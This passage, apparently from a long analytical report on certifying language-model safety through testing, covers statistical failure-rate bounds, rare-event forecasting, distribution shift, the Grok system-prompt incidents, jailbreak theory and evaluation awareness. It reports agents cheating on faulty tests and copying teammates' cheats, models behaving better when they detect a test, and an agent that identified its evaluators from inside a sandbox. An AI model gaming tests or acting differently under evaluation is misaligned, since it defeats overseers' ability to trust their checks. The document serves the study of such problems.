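A model whose true error rate is at most t will almost always pass, and a model that passes almost certainly has a true error rate of at most t + 2δ. With n = 10,000 tests and δ = 0.02, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than δ is at most 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.07%. If t is 5%, the auditor accepts up to 700 errors in the 10,000 tests and concludes that the true rate is at most 9%. Halving δ to 0.01 requires four times as many tests, 40,000, for the same reliability.

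This margin is acceptable for accuracy but far too wide for privacy. Even with t = 0, it would guarantee only that the failure rate is at most 4%, or 40,000 disclosures a day. If all 10,000 tests pass after the same commitment and fresh draw, the zero-failure formula lowers the limit to about 730 disclosures a day at the same reliability, or 300 at 95% confidence.

Commitment prevents a developer from fitting the model to the tests, but not from trying again. A developer who fails could commit to a slightly different model and ask for another draw, which is the problem of the 20 candidates again, so the auditor has to record every attempt. Auditors also can't reuse tests that a developer has seen, and Luck and colleagues conclude that a sound audit system needs a continuous supply of fresh data. Fresh customer conversations could be expensive, because someone has to collect them, remove private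 details and decide what counts as a correct reply.

### Prompts that fail only some of the time

When a model samples its replies, the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next. Let q(x) be the probability, over the random draws, that input x produces a failure. The overall failure rate p is the average of q(x) over the deployment distribution.

Very different models can have the same p. Suppose model A has a 0.1% chance of disclosing data in every conversation, while model B always discloses data in one conversation out of 1,000 and never in the others. Each has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If both pass and the tester reruns the same conversations with new random draws, A will probably fail about three of them, while B will pass them all again. After deployment, anyone who finds one of B's bad prompts can use it repeatedly, whereas A's failures are scattered and hard to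 reproduce.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, measured such probabilities by running each prompt up to 100 times. In a first trial on one model, about 5.5% of replies failed at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. A second trial compared four models on about 225 prompts from a public safety benchmark. The models looked similar with one to three replies per prompt, but repeated sampling showed that their failure rates differed substantially.

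Running a prompt only a few times can easily miss an occasional failure. A prompt that fails in 5% of runs (q = 5%) has an 86% chance of passing three runs without a failure, but only a 0.6% chance of passing 100. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing underestimates operational risk. It does underestimate the number of prompts that can fail, but even one run per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate over many prompts. The 5.5% average at temperature 0 is hard to interpret without results for individual prompts, because a few prompts that always fail would produce the same average as many that fail occasionally.

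If a tester can make only 3,000 runs, running 3,000 different conversations once each is better for bounding p than running 300 conversations ten times each, because repeats add little information about other customers. But the tester needs repeats to find out which conversations come close to failure.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

Near misses provide some information about failures that no test has produced. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, forecasts q(x), which it calls the elicitation probability, for the worst prompt in a set much larger than the one tested.

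The method relies on a regularity in the most dangerous prompts of a test set. Suppose, in an invented example, that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds. The method assumes that it will shrink to two-thirds again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
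|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues give each prompt a score, −log(−log q(x)), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test set to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each score. They extend this line to make the forecast. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, predicts such a line for many distributions far enough into the tail.

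From the line, they forecast three quantities:

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.
- The *behavior frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when each of n prompts runs once, or 1 − (1 − q(x₁))(1 − q(x₂))…(1 − q(xₙ)).

The aggregate risk probably matters most to the company. If each of its million daily conversations had a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a disclosure, no single conversation would look dangerous, but a day without a disclosure would be extremely unlikely.

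For their main experiment, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, instead of sampling many replies.

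The forecast of the worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecast. For the aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

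A smaller experiment was closer to what a certificate would need. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a keyword anywhere in the reply. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the prompt most likely to produce the keyword would do so with a probability above 50%.

The method would tell the company more than that the model passed all 3,000 tests. If the ten highest elicitation probabilities are all around 10⁻¹², a buyer has some reason to expect a failure rate far below 0.1%. If they are around 1%, disclosures are likely to begin soon after launch.

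The method improves on the 3/n limit by assuming a shape for the tail. Only ten points determine the line, so a different sample of prompts can give a noticeably different forecast. The larger sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test sets, while a service can receive a million new prompts every day. The test prompts and later prompts also came from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues note that real attackers would adapt to the model. The method also has trouble with failures that have no near misses. For example, the program in the previous section that disclosed an address whenever a message's digest began with three zeros would have an elicitation probability of exactly 0 or 1 for every message. After 3,000 passes, the ten highest values would all be 0, so there would be no line to extend.

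### Reaching a rare event in stages

Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. In an invented example, a tester wants to know how often a model's reply exceeds 8,000 tokens. The tester runs 100 random prompts and finds that the longest tenth of the replies exceed 900 tokens. The tester then makes small random changes to the prompts behind those replies and keeps only the changed prompts that still produce more than 900 tokens, until there are 100 again. The longest tenth of the new replies exceed 2,500 tokens, so the tester repeats the process from there. If 20 of the next 100 replies exceed 8,000 tokens, the estimate is

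0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%.

Drawing 300 prompts directly would have produced such a reply less than half the time.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its method, RareTrap, needs only the model's replies, and it produced estimates for excessively long replies with as few as 200 evaluations. The paper also measures how often replies from the ten open-weight models degenerated into repetition.

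RareTrap's probabilities refer to an artificial distribution of prompts. The method turns random numbers into prompts using a second language model's vocabulary, and a different second model gives different probabilities. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as a common basis for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in real use. The method also needs a measure of how close each reply is to failure. Length is one such measure, but a disclosure either happens or doesn't, so a tester would need a substitute, such as the elicitation probability.

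*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies much rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The event was a small transformer with one, two or four layers giving a particular token the highest logit. Methods that search for prompts that trigger the event often found none and estimated its probability as exactly zero, even though the true probability was positive.

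Parulekar and Liu's own method works in stages on the model's internal values instead of its prompts, so it requires access to the weights. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the best earlier method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the earlier method could win because it tended to guess too high. A buyer of a privacy certificate might reasonably prefer the earlier method for that reason, since an underestimate means unexpected disclosures. Neither method has been shown to work at the scale of a commercial language model.

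### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers met the same problem decades ago in aircraft software, where a typical requirement was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. In 1993, Butler and Finelli used the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for the probability of at least one failure in n inputs, where p is the probability of failure on each input. A system that just meets the requirement fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take 1.14 million years on average when testing a single copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

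Fixing bugs as they are found doesn't shorten this enough, because each remaining bug is rarer and takes longer to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Extrapolating the trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

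They identified one exception, which is software that rarely receives inputs in service but can be tested quickly. If an input arrives once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing covers more than a million years of use. Language models benefit from the same effect because a tester can run thousands of conversations in parallel, but the company also handles a million conversations a day. To show with 95% confidence that the company should expect no more than one disclosure in a given period, the tester has to run about three times that period's conversations without a disclosure. That means 3 million conversations for a limit of one disclosure a day, or 1.1 billion for one a year, and someone has to judge them all.

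Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a clean record is likely to last. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the probability that it will survive a further time t after running for a time t₀ without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. In the example, after 3,000 clean conversations, the next 3,000, about four minutes of traffic, have an even chance of all being clean too. The chance of getting through the first day without a disclosure is 0.3%.

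An observer with good reasons for confidence can start from a more favorable prior belief. But in an example from Littlewood and Strigini, where 1,000 hours of testing must support an even chance of running a million hours without failure, the observer essentially has to believe the conclusion before the tests begin. A developer's track record gives limited support. If n earlier products all met the requirement and the next one is similar, the probability that it will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2) for someone who started with no opinion. Eight successes in a row give only 90%.

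Fixing a fault can also invalidate the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix may introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that only another long run without failure can restore confidence. This applies strongly to language models, because retraining a model to stop one kind of disclosure changes weights that it also uses for other tasks.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their conclusion from two decades earlier but denied having set a fixed numerical limit. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do, and faster computers had made far more testing possible. With so many tests, they argued, errors in the test equipment and in judging what counts as correct matter more than sample size. An automated judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would send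 about 3,000 of 3 million transcripts to human reviewers. If the reviewers got used to false alarms and dismissed one real disclosure, the record of zero failures would be wrong.

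## Does a result hold in contexts that were not tested?

The 0.1% limit on the failure rate applies only if future conversations come from the same distribution as the tests. They may not, even if the company never changes the weights or the serving software. Customers may start writing in another language or holding longer conversations. The company may rewrite the system prompt, connect another tool, give the model a memory of past cases, or have several copies of it work together.

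### How far a shift can move the failure rate

Suppose the company expands to Portugal. Now 5% of its million daily conversations are in Portuguese, and the rest have the same mix as before. None of the 3,000 tests was in Portuguese.

Statisticians measure the difference between the old distribution P and the new one Q by the total variation distance,

d = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. The inputs on which the model fails are one such set, so

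failure rate under Q ≤ failure rate under P + d.

The same bound holds if the model samples its replies. In the example d is 0.05, so the limit rises from 0.1% to 5.1%.

| d | Upper limit on the failure rate | Disclosures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| 0.05 | 5.1% | 51,000 |
| 1 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

A shift that affects one conversation in a thousand doubles the bound. Nobody can tighten the bound without knowing more about the model, because the model might disclose data in every Portuguese conversation.

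Small shifts are also hard to notice. Given equal numbers of old and new conversations, the best possible classifier would sort a fraction (1 + d)/2 of them correctly, which is only 52.5% for d = 0.05. A real classifier may do worse, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on d.

Another bound applies when the mix of inputs changes but no new inputs appear. If no input becomes more than k times as common, the failure rate can rise at most k-fold. With k = 3, the limit would be 0.3%, even if d were large. This bound doesn't apply to Portuguese inputs, which went from 0% to 5%.

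Neither bound helps if the company changes the system prompt. The model reads that prompt at the start of every conversation, so changing it makes every complete input new, and d is 1. Someone has to run the model with the new prompt to learn how it behaves.

### The same question in other words

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewording a question changes whether a model answers it correctly. They took 500 problems each from GSM8K, the harder MATH-Hard, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects. One language model rewrote each problem, for example as a politer request, a story about a farmer, or a series of smaller questions. A second model discarded any rewrite that changed the correct answer, leaving an average of about 20 per problem. Eight open-weight models then answered every version once at temperature 0, and another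 model graded the answers.

| Model and benchmark | Right on every version | Right on the original | Right on at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% |
| Phi-4, MATH-Hard | 15.2% | 58.8% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH-Hard | 0.0% | 9.0% | 46.6% |

On average across all models and benchmarks, 45.9% of problems went from right to wrong on at least one rewrite, and 28.8% went from wrong to right. Strong models lost more than they gained, partly because they had fewer wrong answers to correct. Phi-4, for example, had only 6.6 points left to gain on GSM8K.

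The "every version" column requires a model to get all 20 rewrites of a problem right. A model that answers each rewrite correctly 95% of the time, independently, would do that only 36% of the time. So Phi-4's 38.2% doesn't mean that a typical rewording lowers its score by 55 points. Single rewrites still caused many errors. Across all models, changing the whitespace turned 11.7% of right answers wrong, and splitting a problem into smaller questions turned 48.9% wrong.

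Some of these changes may come from rounding, which altered 2.5% of final answers in the Detent tests even at temperature 0. No human checked the rewrites or the grades. When Thakur and colleagues used other models to write, check and grade, the 45.9% fell to between 34% and 36%. The effect is still large, but its exact size depends on which models do these tasks.

A sample of real conversations already includes the variety in customers' wording, but a tester who invents conversations should probably add more than one rewording of each. In the study, testing one rewording per problem identified only 30% of the problems whose grade could change, while testing five identified 74% and ten identified 93%. Ten rewordings for each of 3,000 conversations would add 30,000 runs. The benchmarks all have one right answer per question, so the study doesn't show whether a model's handling of private data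 is equally sensitive to wording.

### A changed system prompt

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update late on July 7 to the code that feeds the model had brought back outdated instructions. The company's engineers experimented with removing parts of these instructions and blamed a few lines. Those lines told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, they led Grok to echo the hateful posts in the threads it was reading.

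The update was live for 16 hours. The company in the example would handle about 670,000 conversations in that time.

KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes a statement from xAI that the cause of the posts was "independent of the underlying language model". If that is right, the weights would have matched their hash throughout. But this is xAI's own account, and other things changed at about the same time. PolitiFact notes that Musk announced an improved Grok on July 4, and that xAI edited the chatbot's public instructions that weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The engineers' experiments are better evidence of the cause than the timing, though outsiders can't repeat them without the same model and prompts.

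A reviewer might well have approved the line about being engaging. The new prompt might also have passed tests on friendly posts, because the trouble arose when the instructions were combined with what other users had written.

A system prompt can also have side effects that its wording doesn't suggest. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tested models that researchers had fine-tuned to link two behaviors. When the system prompt asked for one behavior and didn't mention the other, the second appeared in up to 56% of replies. Because the researchers created these links deliberately, the figure is weak evidence about how common such links are in ordinary models.

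An operator who edits the prompt and then reruns a general benchmark may not notice that the model's behavior has changed. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports prompts that changed which evidence a model selected without improving its final verdicts. To check whether a certified result still holds after the edit, the operator has to measure the certified behavior itself.

### Longer conversations

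Many safety tests check only a model's first reply. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta and Google over 51 replies. They used two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who persisted after refusals, and an automated judge labeled each reply safe or unsafe. The judge labeled 85% to 100% of first replies safe, depending on the model and request. That share fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the 51st.

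The simulated user's messages generally became safer over time, while the model's replies became less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model was responding to the accumulated history, including its own earlier concessions. They also point out that a message the judge considered safe could still pursue the harmful goal indirectly. The study shows that safety can decline, but it used only two requests and one judge, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to other models or topics.

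Real users can have a similar effect without trying to make a model misbehave. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) replayed conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and had newer models write the next reply. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0% of replies failed to discourage self-harm, rising to 41.1% with 350 more of the earlier messages in the context. An extra 100 messages made replies that fed delusions about 4 percentage points more common but had no clear effect on flattery. The earlier replies came mostly from GPT-4o, so the newer models were continuing another model's behavior, which might be less common in their own conversations.

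Adding meaningless text to the context can change how often a model refuses harmful tasks. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. When the padding was random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 40% or lower, and GPT-5's stayed high. These rates are hard to interpret as measures of safety because the padding also made some agents incompetent. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks.

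GPT-4.1-nano performed better when the padding was fiction or relevant Wikipedia articles than when it was random tokens, and padding did less damage before the task than after it. A company that connects its model to a document search therefore can't assume that results from short, clean prompts will still hold, or predict in which direction they will change.

### Other agents' work

The largest change in behavior came from showing a model what other agents had done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. Correct code failed that test, so agents could pass it only by cheating, for instance by returning the wrong answer it expected. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

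When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Seeing a cheat explains only part of the rise from 7% to 94%, because the team instructions also said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents who received this sentence but saw no one else's work, 30 cheated. In another experiment, Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. With one accepted cheat, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% with none. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 86% and 9%, and for GPT-5.6 Terra they were 58% and 17%.

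Rejecting the cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents may learn how to cheat from seeing working code that passes, even when it is labeled as rejected.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. So this kind of sensitivity varies between models, and testers can measure it.

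Vaid also tested whether the habit lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of these, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. In this experiment, the effect was much larger when the full conversation was kept than when only notes were passed on.

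A certificate for GPT-5.6 Luna based on agents tested singly might accurately report a cheating rate of 7%. But in a team of 16 that starts at that rate, with agents that act independently at first, the chance that somebody cheats in the first round is

1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 69%.

Once the system accepts one agent's cheat and the other agents see it in the next round, the agents' failures are no longer independent, so multiplying the single-agent rate by the number of agents no longer predicts how many will cheat. The formula 3/n has the same problem if agents are tested separately but deployed together.

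All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and how far cheating spread depended on the problem. In the largest experiment, with networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30% of agents on one problem in networks where honest agents gave no warnings, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the other. Saying that privacy failures spread in the same way would be a guess. The customer-service company could test this by giving its model a file of past cases in which a colleague had confirmed a neighbor's delivery date and the system had marked the case "resolved".

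Some reports describe similar behavior outside controlled experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a platform that automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents looking for good techniques in the library found fraudulent proofs. In another incident, OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much they influenced one another.

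### Can a long enough prompt bring out any behavior?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem that seems to rule out any lasting guarantee about a rare behavior. Their summary of it is that if a model has any chance of showing a behavior, some prompt can trigger it, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. The theorem itself needs three assumptions:

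1. The model is a mixture, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊. Here P gives the probability of any text, P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the small but positive weight of P₋.
2. P₋ behaves badly whatever text came before. If each sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), its expected score is always at most some negative number γ.
3. The components are distinguishable. On average, the logarithm of how much likelier P₋ makes its own next sentence than P₊ does is greater than β, where β is positive.

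The proof works like updating a belief. Each sentence typical of P₋ is evidence that P₋ is the one writing, so after n of them the odds of P₋ against P₊ are roughly

α/(1 − α) × e^(βn).

However small α is, the exponential eventually overwhelms it. The theorem guarantees that a prompt of

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences exists that brings the model's expected score below γ + ε, for any positive ε.

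These prompts can be short. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With β = 5, ε = 0.1 and log(1/α) = 18, the bad component has a weight of about one in 66 million, and five sentences are enough for an attacker. If log(1/α) is 30, the weight is about one in ten trillion, or 160,000 times smaller, and seven sentences are enough.

In a test on Llama 2 13B, the original model was prompted with text from a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable, and it began to behave similarly after about three sentences. A system prompt that asked for good behavior delayed this by about one sentence. The fine-tuned copy was a stand-in for the component P₋, since nobody knows how to extract such a component from a real model.

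The theorem depends mainly on the second assumption. Model A from the previous section had a 0.1% chance of disclosing data in every conversation, whatever the customer wrote. Disclosure has a positive probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply because model A has no component that always misbehaves. It also doesn't apply if every bad persona in a model can return to good behavior partway through a text, or if the model can ignore the sentences an attacker supplies. Any model can be split mathematically into two parts, but whether one part stays bad after every possible prompt depends on the particular model, and assuming that it does comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion.

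Real conversations give the theory some support. In the theorem's extension to conversations, a model's refusals count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker needs more text. A concession would presumably count as evidence against P₊. The slow decline that Salmani and Lewis measured is consistent with this, though other mechanisms could also produce it.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) still treats the question in its title as theoretically open. It drops the mixture and studies small changes to an input that turn a refusal into an answer even though the model still represents the request as harmful. Other papers instead prove guarantees for defenses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyzes SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and goes with the majority of the replies. SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails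 once enough characters change, while the newer one assumes only that it usually does. Both assumptions are plausible for attacks that rely on an exact string of odd characters. But an attacker who persuades the model in ordinary sentences over many turns doesn't depend on exact characters, and the paper treats such conversations as a separate threat.

### Limiting the certificate to approved contexts

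A developer can reply that nobody claimed the certificate covered all these contexts. Salmani and Lewis argue that benchmarks used for legal compliance should specify which real-world conditions they represent, and a certificate could likewise specify the conditions it covers. For the customer-service model, it might apply only to conversations in English of at most 20 messages, with one approved system prompt, two named tools, and no text from other agents.

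This works if software can check each condition before the model replies. For example, it can count the messages and compare the hash of the system prompt with an approved one. A prompt that includes today's date would have a new hash every day, so the tester would have to approve a template and test a range of values for the blanks.

Conditions that need judgment are less exact but can still help. Suppose a language detector sends Portuguese conversations to human staff but misses 1% of them, so 500 of the 50,000 a day reach the model. Even if the model fails on all 500, the limit is 950 disclosures a day from the 950,000 conversations in the tested mix plus 500 from the Portuguese ones. That makes 1,450 a day instead of 51,000.

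A condition such as "ordinary customers only" is much weaker, because it depends on intentions the software can't detect. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory act as a guardrail, but they estimate that the limit would have to be a few sentences, and customers need more than that to explain a problem. The tester still has to check how the model responds to persistent and manipulative users within the approved scope.

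The operator has to enforce the scope because it assembles everything the model reads. The tester is usually no longer involved by then, and customers can't see the system prompt. But this enforcement offers limited protection if the operator's own staff can bypass it. In May 2025, two months before the "MechaHitler" posts, Grok repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, an employee had circumvented the company's code review.

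The July update came through code upstream of the chatbot, so comparing the prompt file in the company's repository with an approved version might have missed it. The software should instead check the fully assembled text, including any markers that the serving software adds, just before the model reads it, and refuse to run if the fixed parts don't match the approved version. People who can edit the prompt shouldn't be able to switch the check off.

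Shared memory and records of other agents' work are the hardest to restrict in this way, because they change constantly and no one can approve their hashes in advance. The operator can keep them out of the context, but this loses much of the benefit of having agents work together. Otherwise the tester has to include bad records in the tests. Vaid recommends this, calling for evaluations in which agents see one another's graded work.

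## Do models behave in tests as they do in use?

Test conversations can all fall within the approved scope and still be easy to tell from real ones. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes, or says, that someone is testing it. If the customer-service model guards private data more carefully when it recognizes a test, it can pass all 3,000 tests without anyone cheating and yet protect real customers' data less carefully.

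### Cues that reveal a test

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use. In a fresh context, they showed it complete transcripts of its own work and asked which were tests. It labeled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests. The standard tests ranged from competition math to scenarios that tempt a model to deceive.

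The model's reasoning pointed mostly to obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for 37 open-weight models. Their ability to detect tests varied largely with the benchmark's format, and it came from training them to follow instructions rather than from their size.

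An agent that can explore its surroundings can find more clues about whether it is being tested. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, put an open-source agent in an isolated test environment. AISI reported that, despite its initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who the agent's human operator was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

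The tests in the example could have similar flaws. If the tester's database holds 40 customers with placeholder names, and every conversation ends with a request for somebody else's address, even a weak model could notice that it is being tested.

### Why honest passes can mislead

Suppose the model discloses data with probability a when it treats a conversation as a test, and with probability b when it treats it as real. It treats a share D of the tests as tests, and also a share F of the real conversations. Then

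failure rate in the tests = D × a + (1 − D) × b

failure rate in service = F × a + (1 − F) × b

In an invented example, a model suspects a test in 99% of tests (D) and 5% of real conversations (F), close to GPT-5.2's detection rates. It never discloses data when it suspects a test (a = 0) and discloses data 1% of the time otherwise (b = 1%). Its failure rate is therefore 0.01% in the tests and 0.95% in service. It has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and would then disclose data in about 9,500 conversations a day. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.01% rate.

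The total variation bound from the previous section doesn't help either. A detector that flags 98.9% of tests and 5.38% of real conversations shows that the two distributions are at least 0.935 apart, so the bound can't guarantee a failure rate below 93% in service.

Test results can also overstate the danger a model poses. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a technical report for AISI (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes evaluation awareness from simulation awareness, which is a model's belief that the services or people it deals with aren't real. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, while one that thinks nobody can get hurt may behave worse.

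### Recognizing a test and acting on it

The example assumed that the model acts on what it detects, but a model that can detect a test may not act on its suspicion or mention it. GPT-5.2 could identify almost every test when asked, but usually didn't bring it up otherwise. Williams and colleagues had a second model read GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts, depending on the group of tests. In real conversations, the rate was 0.018%.

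Metagaming is a broader behavior in which the model reasons about how someone will check or grade its work. It occurred in 62% to 76% of the alignment-test transcripts and 0.12% of real conversations.

A low rate of remarks about being tested may become harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. If a later model mentions tests less often, it may have become worse at recognizing them, or it may still recognize them but no longer write that down.

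Developers can also examine a model's internal states for signs that awareness of a test affects its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. An investigator with access to the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of behavioral tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

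That measure requires more than recognition, because there must be some effect on a choice. But it doesn't show whether the effect made the choice safer or changed the outcome of the test. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Readers therefore can't use the 43% to correct the test results.

To find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior, researchers have to alter that awareness and keep everything else the same. They can write the beginning of the model's reasoning, with or without a remark about a test, and let the model continue. They can also suppress the model's internal representations of being tested, which Anthropic tried with Claude Mythos Preview.

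Results so far are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which verbalized awareness of being tested had little causal effect on open-weight reasoning models. It also cites a study by Aranguri and Bloom in which such awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. In other work, models fine-tuned on documents about how evaluations are designed scored safer without mentioning a test, so counting mentions of tests would have missed the change. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned tests much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on behavior so far.

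A small experiment from November 2026, described in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but has stricter safeguards. A single model hash could therefore cover both products.

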